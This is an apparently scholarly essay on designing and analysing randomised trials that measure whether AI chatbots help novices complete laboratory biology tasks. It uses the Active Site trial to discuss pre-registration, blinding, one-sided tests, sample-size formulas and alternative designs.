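A weak model would only partly hide which group a participant is in. Many people now use chatbots often enough to recognise a poor one within an hour, and over eight weeks nearly everyone would probably guess. A weak model would also affect participants' work. It may explain basic terms well, which would hide part of the strong model's benefit, or it may lead people to try approaches that don't work, which would make the strong model look better than it is. Either way, the trial would no longer measure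 how much AI helps beyond what the internet provides.

A third arm would help keep some participants from knowing which group they are in, though the trial would need more participants. One group would have the internet alone, another a weak model and the third a strong one. Participants with a model could be kept unsure which one they had, and the internet-only group would still provide the base rate.

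Deliberately giving people a useless chatbot would be harder to justify. *Principles and Guidelines* requires ethics approval and a debriefing for any study that deceives its participants. In a wet lab, novices might also follow the bad advice while handling real equipment and chemicals.

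## What should be fixed before anyone sees the results?

Blinding stops analysts from favouring an arm, but only until they are unblinded. After that, they can see which of the many reasonable analyses make AI look helpful. The choice can matter a lot. In Active Site's cell culture results, the P value was 0.059 among everyone randomised and 0.025 among those who kept attending. A team that had fixed nothing in advance could have made the second figure its main finding, moved the other tasks to an appendix and announced that AI significantly improves laboratory skills, without misreporting any number.

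### Registering the trial and the analysis

A pre-registration is a time-stamped public record of a trial's design and main analysis, made before the study begins. Researchers can still change their primary outcome later to suit the results, but readers can detect the change by comparing the paper with the record. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives this as a reason to write down the primary outcome in advance.

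A statistical analysis plan goes into more detail. It specifies which participants to include in each analysis, which statistical test to use, how to treat missing results and which subgroups to compare. A team that makes these decisions after seeing the results can try different combinations until one gives a statistically significant result, even though each decision may look minor.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial on the preregistration site AsPredicted before participants began. They registered the analysis plan there after the trial had started but before unblinding. Their paper gives the registry numbers but not the dates, so it doesn't show how late they registered the plan.

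Registering a plan after a study has started is usually a weakness. The *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* asks whether researchers have already collected any data, and discourages the answer "yes". This matters less in a blinded trial, where the combined results of both arms don't show which arm is ahead. Waiting also let the team see that successes were rare and choose a suitable test. Still, registering a full plan at the start and adding later changes as dated amendments would have shown readers more clearly which decisions the data had influenced.

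### What exactly is the trial estimating?

An estimand is the exact quantity a trial is designed to estimate. "Does AI help?" is too vague because it doesn't specify what counts as success or how to count people who leave. Active Site's primary estimand was the difference between the arms in the proportion of participants who succeeded at all three core tasks. Active Site counted all participants in the arm they were assigned to, even if they left or broke the rules. Statisticians call this a treatment policy strategy because it measures the effect of a policy of offering people AI, whatever they then do with it.

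Under this rule, people who left count as failures unless they had already succeeded. Nobody with poor attendance had met the primary outcome.

Counting dropouts as failures keeps the two arms comparable, and giving up is one way a real novice fails, though someone who left in the second week for a job might have succeeded by the eighth. For cell culture, AI's advantage was 13.6 percentage points among all participants and 17.2 among those who kept attending. These are different estimands, and naming one in advance stops a team from choosing whichever gives the more attractive result.

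The plan used a different rule, called a hypothetical strategy, for the time people took to succeed. If someone left on day 10 without succeeding, the analysis used their first ten days and treated the rest as unknown. The result estimates how long success would have taken if nobody had left. This assumes that the people who left would have done about as well as those who stayed, which is doubtful if some of them left because they were struggling.

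### Four changes along the way

Hong and colleagues describe three changes to the tasks' requirements and one to the statistical test.

| Change | When | What the team could know | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier pass mark for moving on from pipetting | Day 2 | Many people were failing | Low |
| Smaller amount of assembled DNA required | Before anyone submitted a sample | No results existed for this task | Very low |
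| Lower pass mark for producing the virus | After the trial, before unblinding | Possibly everyone's results, but not their arms | Moderate, because it affects the primary outcome |
| Fisher's exact test in place of a z-test | After the start, before unblinding | Few people had succeeded overall | Low |

The change to the DNA requirement is the easiest to accept. The original requirement didn't fit the capacity of the participants' kit, and the team corrected it before there were any results to influence the decision.

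The pipetting change let more people start the other tasks without changing the definition of success. The team made the change blind, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour one arm, but it probably didn't affect both arms equally. The internet-only arm needed more attempts at pipetting, so a strict entry requirement would have delayed that arm more. Relaxing the requirement may therefore have removed an advantage that the AI arm would have had on later tasks.

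The virus change deserves the most scrutiny, because success at this task is part of the primary outcome. The team set the new mark to match what its own staff could achieve, which is better than basing it on participants' results. However, the organisers chose to supply the small amounts of DNA that prompted the change, and a pilot with the same amounts might have revealed the problem before the trial.

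*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers who change a primary outcome report both the original and the revised analysis. The headline results from Active Site use the new mark. There were only nine successes on the primary outcome, so readers would benefit from knowing how many depended on the change.

### How much did the choice of test matter?

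A z-test assumes that the difference between two success rates roughly follows a bell curve. This works well when both arms have many successes and failures, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least five expected successes in each arm. Active Site had nine in total, or about 4.5 expected per arm. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting every way nine successes could have been split between arms of 76 and 77 people.

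For the primary outcome, the z-test would have given a P value of about 0.64 instead of 0.759, which leads to the same conclusion. For cell culture, the choice mattered more. The simplest form of the z-test gives 0.042 among all 153 participants, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, while Fisher's test gives 0.059. (A common correction to the z-test also brings it to 0.059.)

The team chose between these tests before unblinding, and the more cautious test made finding an effect of AI less likely. Choosing after unblinding would in effect have meant choosing whether to report a significant benefit.

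### Why a blind change is less dangerous

If AI made no difference to anyone, each participant would get the same result in either arm, and only the random draw would decide how many of the successful people were in the AI arm. This is true for any pass mark, as long as whoever sets it doesn't know who is in which arm. Even a mark chosen after studying the combined results would keep the chance of wrongly finding an effect at 5% or less.

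Analysts who know which participants had AI help can try several defensible pass marks and keep the one that favours AI. With three independent pass marks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. Pass marks for the same task overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

Changing the pass mark while blinded to the arms still carries some risk. Someone may have worked out who was in which arm, perhaps from a laboratory notebook. An easier mark also changes the question, because it measures a less demanding achievement. And a team that wanted to find no effect could make a difference hard to detect without knowing the arms, by choosing a mark that almost everyone passed or almost everyone failed. Active Site's change to the virus task made a difference easier to detect, because a lower mark could only add successes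 to an outcome that few people achieved.

### A test that looks in one direction

Active Site's main test was one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit from AI. If all nine successes on the primary outcome had been in the internet-only arm, the test would have given a P value of 1. A test for harm would have given about 0.001, which would have been strong evidence that AI made people less likely to succeed.

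Hong and colleagues justify using a one-sided test on the grounds that their hypothesis was that AI would help. This is reasonable for a biosecurity question, since a regulator worried about misuse needs to know whether AI makes novices more capable. A two-sided test with the same power and threshold would also need nearly a quarter more participants. The team specified the direction in the pre-registration, so it didn't switch to a one-sided test to make a borderline result significant.

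A one-sided test is harder to defend for a university that wants to know whether chatbots help its students, because bad advice could leave them worse off. In the DNA assembly task, for example, the AI arm did slightly worse, but the one-sided P value of 0.752 can't show whether AI did harm. The confidence interval is more useful because it extends in both directions, from 14.9 percentage points worse with AI to 9.2 points better.

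A one-sided threshold of 0.05 is easier to meet than a two-sided one. The per-protocol result for cell culture had a one-sided P value of 0.025, which would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test, right at the conventional threshold.

### Several outcomes and a stricter threshold

The trial tested each of its four secondary outcomes separately at the 0.05 threshold. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%. The actual chance was probably lower, because the same people attempted every task and Fisher's test has a false positive rate below 5% when few people succeed.

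Researchers can fix the order of tests in advance and test the secondary outcomes only if the primary one is significant, instead of dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Under that rule, Active Site's formal testing would have stopped at the primary outcome, and the cell culture result would have been a lead to follow up in the next trial.

In their discussion, Hong and colleagues write that access to language models "did improve cell culture performance". The planned comparison of success rates among all participants doesn't establish that. The claim relies on the per-protocol analysis and an exploratory analysis of timing, both of which have weaknesses that the main comparison doesn't.

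*Principles and Guidelines* proposes a much stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. It also suggests grading evidence with words such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of just calling results significant or not significant. It argues that early studies set precedents in a young field where researchers have many choices to make. None of Active Site's comparisons of success rates would come close to meeting the 0.005 threshold, though the proposal appeared after the trial had finished.

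Tightening the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 in a one-sided test would require about 1.7 times as many participants for the same power. Applying the stricter threshold mechanically to safety questions is also risky, because missing a real effect may do more harm than a false alarm. A company could find dangerous uplift with a P value of 0.01, call it unproven, and release its model. The stricter threshold makes sense for claims that AI helps novices, but failing to meet it shouldn't count as evidence that a model is safe.

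### Planned and unplanned analyses

The pre-registration included the primary outcome, the direction of the test and a milestone for each task. The analysis plan added the timing analyses and comparisons by reasoning ability, biology experience and experience with language models. After unblinding, the team added statistical models that pool evidence from all five tasks, and comparisons by how much people had used language models or YouTube.

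An unplanned (post-hoc) analysis can be right, and may be the only way to learn from something unexpected, but readers usually can't tell how many other analyses the researchers tried first. Hong and colleagues reduce this problem by labelling the pooled analysis as post-hoc and reporting the results of all four models they fitted. They are less clear about their step-by-step analysis of progress, which they call exploratory in the main text without saying when they planned it.

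Researchers can also drop the post-hoc label when they summarise their work for a wider audience. Active Site's online summary gives the success rates for the primary outcome, then a "best estimate" of uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the post-hoc model, while the planned analysis gave a wider one, from 0.24 to 2.62. Someone who read only the summary would think the trial had measured its main result more precisely than it did.

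### Open code and data

Even a team that follows its plan can make mistakes in carrying it out. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, in fields that require authors to share data and code. Active Site has published its registration appendix, its analysis plan, and the code for both its planned and post-hoc analyses, with instructions for reproducing the analyses.

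*Principles and Guidelines* distinguishes four levels of openness. At the first, researchers disclose what they did, and at the second they share their materials. At the third, an independent party verifies those materials, which includes running the code to confirm that it produces the published numbers. At the fourth, other researchers repeat the analysis, try reasonable alternatives or run a new trial. Active Site's disclosure is good and it has shared a lot, but the paper's data availability section links only to the registration appendix and the analysis plan, and gives no location for anonymised data on individual participants.

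Releasing the chatbot conversations requires care because eight weeks of them could identify a participant, and some of the advice might be unsuitable for publication. A table of each participant's arm, attendance and success at each task would be much less sensitive and enough to check most of the main results.

### Who pays, and who approves publication?

Sentinel Bio, the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation helped pay for the trial. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models they were testing, for help with study design and operations. They declare no competing interests.

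Some contact with the companies was probably unavoidable, because the trial used models without their usual safety filters. METR suggests pooled contributions from AI companies as one way to pay for more trials. Pooling makes it harder for any one company to influence the work, but a finding that AI gives novices little help with virus production would still suit every company that sells a chatbot. METR's alternative, having government AI safety institutes run the trials, would avoid this particular conflict of interest.

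Pre-registration and blinding limit what a funder can do once a trial has started, but they don't protect against a design that was biased from the beginning, because researchers can pre-register a task that is far too hard as easily as a good one. There is no sign that this happened at Active Site, whose team expected many more people to succeed, but the possibility makes the funders' role in the design important. The funders had no authority over the design, but Hong and colleagues don't say what role, if any, the funders had in the analysis.

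A board that decides on publication, as Active Site's advisory board did, creates a risk of bias even if no funders sit on it. If it approved reassuring results and withheld alarming ones, the published evidence would make AI look safer than it is. Pre-registration helps here too, because outsiders who know that a trial took place can ask what happened to it. Researchers could also commit in advance to publishing the main success rates, whatever they are, and ask the board to decide only which technical details to leave out. The board could make most of those decisions before unblinding. For sensitive details in reports on AI models, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving the full information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

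### Which reporting standard should a trial follow?

| Standard | Written for | Contents | Main limitation for uplift trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 | Reports of randomised trials, mainly in medicine | 30 items | Covers how to report a trial, not how to design one |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | AI companies' reports of chemical and biological tests | 28 criteria | The criteria are for benchmarks, with only preliminary advice on uplift studies |
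| *Principles and Guidelines* | Randomised trials of AI's effects on people | 33 guidelines on design, analysis and reporting | Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research |

CONSORT, a checklist that dates from 1996, has the longest record. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the latest version in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. It has a new section on open science and asks authors to report and explain important changes made after a trial began. They cite a review of 16,604 trials, which found that reports in journals endorsing CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the checklist caused the improvement.

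Hong and colleagues state that their study meets the CONSORT 2025 requirements. That is largely true, and their disclosure of the four changes is a good example of what the checklist is for. But besides the missing registration dates, the title doesn't identify the study as a randomised trial, and the main text doesn't report whether anyone in either arm was harmed. A badly designed trial can satisfy every item on the checklist by describing its flaws clearly, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to measure quality.

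For a new uplift trial, CONSORT is the best starting point, and *Principles and Guidelines* has useful additions on matters such as model versions and secret use of AI. It describes its guidelines as interdependent and expresses doubt that a partial version would work, but a small team could still benefit from adopting some of them.

*STREAM* asks companies what evidence would overturn their conclusions about a model's risk, and whether they registered the answer before seeing the results. Its criteria don't cover these trials, but the idea would be worth borrowing. *Principles and Guidelines* similarly asks researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would matter in practice. Hong and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of meaningful uplift for novices, so for now each team would have to set its own threshold and justify it.

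## How many participants does a multi-step procedure need?

Once a team has decided how large a gain would matter, it can calculate how many people it must recruit to have a good chance of detecting a gain of that size. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power. A trial with 90% power will detect a real effect of the chosen size nine times in ten.

Calculating the sample size is harder when success means completing several tasks, because researchers must guess how often people will succeed at each task and how often the same people will succeed at all of them. Active Site's guesses were too high, and its trial had much less power than planned.

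### The formula

For a comparison of two success rates, the usual formula is:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

In this formula, n is the number of people in each arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates in the internet-only and AI arms. The significance threshold determines z_α, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%, because 5% of the area under a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The power determines z_β, which is 1.282 for 90% power, because 10% of the area lies more than 1.282 standard deviations above the mean. With these choices, the first term is always 8.56.

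The term in square brackets is the chance variation, which is greatest when success rates are near 50%. The gap between the two rates usually has a larger effect on the number of participants needed. The formula squares this gap, so a trial needs about four times as many people to detect a gain half as large.

In the invented trial, where AI raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, the formula gives about 320 people per arm. The trial had 50, so its power was only about 31%.

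### Active Site's plan

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to succeed at all three core tasks. The two variation terms are 0.153 and 0.241, which add up to 0.393 before rounding. The gap between the two rates is 0.216, which is 0.0467 squared. Dividing 0.393 by 0.0467 and multiplying by 8.56 gives 72 people per arm. A common variant of the formula, which bases part of the variation on the average of the two rates, gives 75, the number in the paper.

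The team aimed to recruit 160 people instead of 150 to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153. But the trial counted most dropouts as failures, which lowers both success rates and the gap between them. If 16% of each arm failed by dropping out, the expected rates would fall to 15.8% and 33.9%, and the trial would need 93 people per arm. So the five extra people per arm were too few, unless the assumed rates already allowed for dropouts.

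### How correlation changes the expected rate

The 18.8% came from separate guesses for the three core tasks. For the internet-only arm, the team assumed success rates of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for assembling DNA and 42% for producing the virus. Multiplying these rates gives only 13.0%.

Multiplying is correct if success at one task says nothing about a person's chances at another. Of 100 people, 53 would succeed at cell culture, and 42% of those 53, or about 22, would also produce the virus. If careful or persistent people tend to succeed at both, the overlap is larger. For two tasks with success rates a and b and a correlation of ρ, the share of people who succeed at both is:

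a × b + ρ × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production. This raises the share who succeed at both from 22.3% to 32.1%. Multiplying that by the 58.5% success rate for DNA assembly gives 18.8% who succeed at all three.

The assumed rates for the AI arm were 58%, 85.5% and 63%. The same calculation gives 39.4%, but the paper reports 40.4%. The paper's figure came from simulations, so the difference may be a mistake or random error. It matters little, since a target of 39.4% would have needed about seven more people per arm.

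The assumed rates also fit poorly with the trial's rules. Participants could attempt the virus task only after succeeding at cell culture, so no arm could have more people produce the virus than succeed at cell culture. Yet the team assumed that 63% of the AI arm would produce the virus and 58% would succeed at cell culture. The virus rates make sense only as the success rates of people who reached that task. In that case, the team should simply have multiplied the three rates, which gives 13.0% and 31.2%, and it would have needed about 85 people per arm. This problem was much smaller than the errors in the task rates themselves.

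### What happens as steps are added

Suppose a procedure has several independent steps, each with a 50% success rate without AI and 60% with it. The table shows how many people a trial would need, with the same one-sided 5% test and 90% power, if it measured only whether participants finished the whole procedure.

| Procedure | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Gap in percentage points | Risk ratio | People needed per arm |
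|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 50% | 60% | 10.0 | 1.2 | about 420 |
| Two steps | 25% | 36% | 11.0 | 1.4 | about 300 |
| Three steps | 12.5% | 21.6% | 9.1 | 1.7 | about 290 |
| Four steps | 6.3% | 13.0% | 6.7 | 2.1 | about 330 |
| Six steps | 1.6% | 4.7% | 3.1 | 3.0 | about 530 |
| Ten steps | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 | 6.2 | about 2,300 |
| Three steps, AI helps with only one | 12.5% | 15.0% | 2.5 | 1.2 | about 3,250 |

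A three-step procedure needs fewer participants than a one-step procedure. AI's help accumulates across the steps, so the risk ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.7, while the difference in success rates between the arms barely shrinks. Success rates further from 50% also vary less by chance. Beyond three steps, the risk ratio keeps growing, but successes become too rare to measure it well. With six steps, 530 people in the internet-only arm would produce only about eight successes.

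The last row is the most worrying for laboratory work. If AI helps with only one of three steps, its help doesn't accumulate and people still fail at the other two, so the trial needs more than ten times as many participants as when AI helps with all three. A team that expects uneven help should therefore not make completing the whole procedure its only primary outcome.

### What went wrong

Active Site expected AI to help with every core task, and it made a separate guess for each one.

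| Outcome | Assumed rates, internet-only and AI | Assumed gain | Observed rates, internet-only and AI | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% and 58% | +5 | 55.3% and 68.8% | +13.6 |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% and 85.5% | +27 | 18.4% and 15.6% | −2.8 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% and 63% | +21 | 11.8% and 18.2% | +6.3 |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% and 40.4% | +21.6 | 6.6% and 5.2% | −1.4 |

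The guess of 53% for cell culture in the internet-only arm was almost exactly right. However, Hong and colleagues write elsewhere that success at this task was much higher than they had anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with that guess. The guess for assembling DNA was three times too high. If the guess for the virus referred only to people who reached that task, it was about twice the observed rate of 21%.

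The team was also wrong about where AI would help. It expected the largest gain in assembling DNA, where the AI arm did slightly worse, and the smallest in cell culture, where the AI arm had its largest lead. Even with accurate base rates, a difference in the primary outcome could have been hard to detect because AI's effect varied so much between tasks.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the 6.6% base rate. They report 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. At that base rate, these odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% in the AI arm. The reported power looks too high, because an exact calculation for Fisher's exact test, which the trial used, gives about 24% and 58%.

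Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial would probably have missed a true doubling of the success rate. They combined the observed base rate with hypothetical effects. This avoids the circularity of calculating power from the effect the trial found, which only restates the P value.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With five successes in the internet-only arm, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 successes for a significant result, a risk ratio of about 2.6. If AI had truly doubled the success rate, any significant result from a trial with that base rate would have overestimated the effect.

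### How many people would a new trial need?

A low base rate means a trial needs more participants when the team wants to detect a proportional gain, but not when it wants to detect a fixed number of extra successes per hundred people. The next table applies the formula to both cases, again with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power.

| Base rate | People per arm to detect a doubling | People per arm to detect a gain of 15 percentage points |
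|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 810 | about 70 |
| 6.6% (observed by Active Site) | about 350 | about 90 |
| 10% | about 210 | about 110 |
| 20% | about 90 | about 150 |
| 40% | about 20 | about 190 |

These figures come from the formula, not from Hong and colleagues, and are slightly too low for Fisher's exact test. At the 6.6% base rate, a trial using that test would need about 380 people per arm to detect a doubling and about 105 to detect a 15-point gain.

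METR uses a gain of 15 percentage points as its example of a future result that would matter for policy. A trial only a little larger than Active Site's could detect a gain of that size, but from a base rate of 6.6%, it would more than triple the success rate. Detecting smaller gains would require a much larger trial.

According to METR, most of the costs of such a trial are fixed, so doubling the number of participants would not double the total cost. But the wage bill grows with the number of participants. A trial with 350 people per arm would have 547 more participants than Active Site's. At the roughly $4,200 each that Active Site offered for its eight-week round in 2026, paying these extra participants would take about $2.3 million, more than the whole 2025 trial cost. The larger trial would also need more than four times as many places at the bench, or several rounds in the same laboratory.

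The base rate is also less certain than the table might suggest. The five successes among 76 people in the 2025 trial are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Detecting a doubling would take more than 1,000 people per arm at the bottom of that range and about 130 at the top. METR counts establishing a baseline for novices as one of the trial's main achievements, and it is still a large improvement on guesswork.

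### The same people succeeded at several tasks

Active Site explains the low rate of overall success by saying that the probability of completing all three core tasks is the product of the probabilities for each. That would be true only if the tasks were independent. In the internet-only arm, the product of the observed rates is about 1.2%, or less than one of the 76 participants, but five people completed all three tasks. In the AI arm, the product is about 2.0%, or one or two people, but four completed all three.

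The entry requirement for the virus task accounts for part of this. We can allow for it by multiplying only the rates for the virus and DNA tasks, which gives about 1.7 expected successes in the internet-only arm and 2.2 in the AI arm. The actual numbers are still higher. If success on the two tasks were unrelated, five or more people in the internet-only arm would succeed at both only about 1% of the time.

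The correlation between success at assembling DNA and success at producing the virus was about 0.35 in the internet-only arm and 0.17 in the AI arm, whereas the plan had assumed that success at assembling DNA was unrelated to success at the other tasks. Both estimates are rough because so few people succeeded, but a statistical comparison by Hong and colleagues, which used all five tasks, also supports the conclusion that success on different tasks was related. Models that allowed some participants to be more skilled overall predicted results much better than models that ignored differences between people.

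This clustering reduced the number of participants the trial needed. If success at each task had been independent, the base rate for completing all three would have been 1.2%, and a trial would need about 2,100 people per arm to detect a doubling, instead of 350. A planner who multiplies task rates can therefore overestimate the sample size. Assuming a strong correlation without evidence is just as risky, because it can lead the planner to recruit too few people.

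Clustering also means that help for weaker participants may not show up in the primary outcome. Someone who completes cell culture because of a chatbot but can't assemble DNA counts as a success for cell culture but not in the combined primary outcome.

### Larger pilots and more time

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to get realistic base rates. Small pilots are almost useless for this, as the table shows for three pilots, each with a 20% success rate.

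| Pilot result | Base rates compatible with it (95% interval) | People per arm to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 succeed | 3% to 56% | about 810 at the low end; a rate of 56% cannot double |
| 8 of 40 succeed | 9% to 36% | about 240 down to 30 |
| 20 of 100 succeed | 13% to 29% | about 155 down to 45 |

In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people in the internet-only arm finished within two attempts. That is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, even before considering the help they got from experts.

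A pilot for estimating the base rate needs only an internet-only group, which halves its size. It should have the same time limit, stock list and rules on staff help as the main trial, since relaxing any of them could raise the success rate. Under those conditions, paying forty people for eight weeks at the 2026 wage would cost about $168,000, and the pilot would delay the main trial by at least two months while new models came out.

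A cheaper option is to pilot each task separately for a week or two. This could have revealed that assembling DNA was much harder than expected, but it wouldn't show how people divide their time among tasks or whether the same people succeed at several of them. The team would still have to guess the correlation between tasks, and should calculate the sample size for several plausible values.

Hong and colleagues also suggest giving participants more time. If more weeks raised the base rate from 6.6% to 20%, the number of participants needed to detect a doubling would fall from about 350 to 90 per arm. But each participant would cost more, and more of them might drop out. The trial would also measure a different effect, because AI could help people finish sooner without changing how many eventually finish.

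### Adjusting the size during the trial

A team can also start with its best guess of the success rate and check it partway through. In a blinded re-estimation, the analysts look at the overall success rate without separating the arms. If successes are rarer than expected, the team recruits more people. This barely affects the chance of a false positive, because the analysts can't see which arm is doing better.

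Active Site's plan implied an overall success rate of 29.6%, or about 45 successes among 153 people, but only nine succeeded. Even without knowing who was in which arm, analysts could have worked out that the gap between the arms was at most 11.7 percentage points, about half the planned gain. The gap would be that large if all nine successes were in the AI arm.

The team could not use this information because all participants started at the same time, and the eight weeks were nearly over when the shortage of successes became clear. To re-estimate the sample size, a team has to recruit in waves. The plan would have predicted about 12 successes in a first wave of 40 people. Seeing only two would have been a strong warning, because that result is compatible with overall success rates only up to about 17%.

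Recruiting in waves keeps the laboratory open longer, and later participants may have newer models. The comparison remains fair if the team randomly splits each wave between the arms and accounts for the wave in the analysis, but the result describes a mixture of models. The team also needs to set a maximum size for the trial in advance. With an overall success rate of 5.9%, detecting a doubling would take about 610 people per arm, and many funders would rather stop or redesign the tasks than pay for that.

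In another kind of adaptive design, an independent committee compares the arms during the trial and can stop it early if the benefit is already clear or is very unlikely to appear. Each look adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to be stricter. Testing at the 5% threshold both halfway through and at the end would raise the false alarm rate to about 8%. The committee would also learn little from a halfway look in a trial where most successes come late.

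### Testing each part separately

Independent segments, which Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, prevent early failures from reducing the number of people who attempt later work. A later analysis of Active Site's data shows how severe this loss can be within a single task. Rodriguez and colleagues used laboratory notebooks to follow the AI arm through the DNA task:

- 60 of the 77 people requested materials
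- 33 used the right DNA fragments in their last attempt
- 29 of those also used a suitable method
- 12 succeeded

So only 29 people had a chance of succeeding at the hands-on part of their last attempt. If the internet-only arm also had 29 such people, and AI raised success at this part from 30% to 50%, the trial would have about 48% power to detect the increase. If the organisers had given everyone the right fragments and method for a separate hands-on test, all 77 people in each arm could have taken part, and the power would have been about 83%. The comparison would also have been fairer, because it would have included everyone randomised.

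Giving participants a correct starting point for each segment can reveal the answer to the previous one. Organisers can avoid this by collecting everyone's final attempt at one segment before handing out materials for the next, or by using unrelated material in each. They also have to account for testing several outcomes. Adding up the segment results doesn't show how many people could complete the whole procedure, because in a real project nobody replaces a failed intermediate product. A segmented trial could end with a full run, but participants would have fewer hours for it.

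Testing each step separately still requires enough participants. If AI really raises success at cell culture from 55% to 69%, as Active Site's results suggest, a trial needs about 215 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase. Active Site's trial had only about a 50% chance.

### Balancing the arms and using people as their own comparison

Researchers can reduce chance variation by stratifying, which means balancing the arms on a trait measured in advance, such as reasoning ability, and adjusting for it in the analysis.

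Using applicants' test scores would modestly reduce the number of participants needed. A link as strong as the one between reasoning scores and cell culture at Active Site explains about a tenth of the variation in success, so it would reduce the number needed by about a tenth. For an outcome that only 6% of people achieve, the same link would reduce it by about 2%. Testing applicants before assignment is cheap enough to be worth doing, but it wouldn't have given the trial enough statistical power for its primary outcome.

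A crossover design removes much more of the variation. Each person does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, so the comparison is between two results from the same person. Suppose AI raises success from 50% to 60%, and a person's results on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.40. A crossover trial would need about 250 people in total, compared with about 840 for two separate arms. But each person would have to complete two periods of work, so laboratory time would fall proportionally less than the number of participants.

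The main weakness of a crossover trial is carry-over, where the effect of the first period lasts into the second. Researchers in a drug trial can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but someone who has learned from a chatbot how to keep cells free of contamination won't forget it during a two-week break.

Suppose people who start with AI keep half of its benefit when they lose access. Their success rate without AI is then 55% instead of 50%, so the average rate without AI across both orders is 52.5%. The measured gain falls from 10 percentage points to 7.5, and the number of people needed rises from about 250 to 450. Randomising the order balances general improvement from practice across both conditions, but it does not correct for learning that comes only from AI.

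Carry-over is therefore a serious problem in a trial of how beginners acquire skills, because a crossover design treats learning from the first period as contamination, and that learning is part of what the trial is meant to measure. Crossovers suit experienced researchers better. These researchers vary widely in skill, so comparing each person with themselves is valuable, and they probably have less basic technique to learn in the first period. Even with experienced researchers, using two different tasks would be safer than repeating one.

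### Is statistical power the right goal?

Romero-Severson and colleagues think that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis testing. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, that success is too hard to measure, and that regulators don't currently face a go or no-go decision that needs a single answer. They would record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and give equal weight to the numerical results and to observations of how people use AI.

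Their best argument is that such a record can help identify remedies. For example, ChatGPT gave instructions to press a red button that did not exist. If novices depend on a model to operate a machine, a developer might reduce misuse by having the model refuse to give specific operating instructions, although this would also hinder legitimate beginners. This remedy could not have been identified from a success rate alone.

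One proposed rule of thumb for the size of the AI arm is to divide one by the probability that the imagined attacker would stop using AI after a recent failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of stopping, the arm needs at least 100 people, because researchers want to detect successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time.

This rule is hard to defend. An attacker's chance of giving up is not the same as the chance that AI turns a failure into a success, and the paper doesn't explain why the two should be equal. Even if they were, an event that happens to 1% of people has only a 63% chance of occurring at least once among 100 participants. Raising that to 95% would take about 300. A single success in the AI arm also wouldn't be evidence of uplift. Finally, the rule allows very small studies of less determined attackers. If they had a 20% chance of giving up, the AI arm would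 need only five people, the same number as at Los Alamos.

Researchers randomise and recruit many participants because people differ, so the objection about variability is also unconvincing. Five people per arm are too few to average out these differences. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a one-sided Fisher's test with five people per arm would detect the difference only about 14% of the time.

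*Principles and Guidelines* lists low power among the threats to a trial's statistical conclusions, because a small study can miss a real effect or produce an estimate too imprecise to trust. It recommends reporting the size of an effect with a confidence interval instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A team that does this can choose its sample size by deciding how narrow the interval should be. For success rates near 50%, an interval of 10 percentage points either side of the estimated gain needs about 190 people per arm, so a trial may need to be large even without a hypothesis test.

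Small studies are still useful for finding common problems. If a third of novices run into the same difficulty with a chatbot, a study of five people has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. The team can then fix a confusing interface or a badly designed task before running an expensive trial. But measuring whether AI makes mistakes more or less common requires comparing arms with enough people in each.

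Romero-Severson and colleagues concede much of this. They write that larger studies are more informative, all else being equal, and that measuring the size of any uplift would take more participants than they had. They also propose running large studies, perhaps through a consortium, to find out where uplift occurs, then using the results to build cheaper tests.

A large trial can also collect the kind of detail they want. Rodriguez and colleagues could trace the mistakes in the DNA task only because Active Site kept the conversations and notebooks.

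## What can be learned when few participants finish?

Only nine of the 153 people in Active Site's trial succeeded at all three core tasks. The other 144 all count as failures on the primary outcome, whether they came close or barely started.

### What a yes-or-no outcome leaves out

Medical researchers often face the same problem. A patient with a head injury may die, survive with a severe disability or recover well, and a trial that counts only good recoveries treats the first two results as equal. An ordinal outcome keeps the categories and ranks them. Long, Wiegers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* that collapsing a ranked scale to yes or no always loses information, because nobody can recover the original categories.

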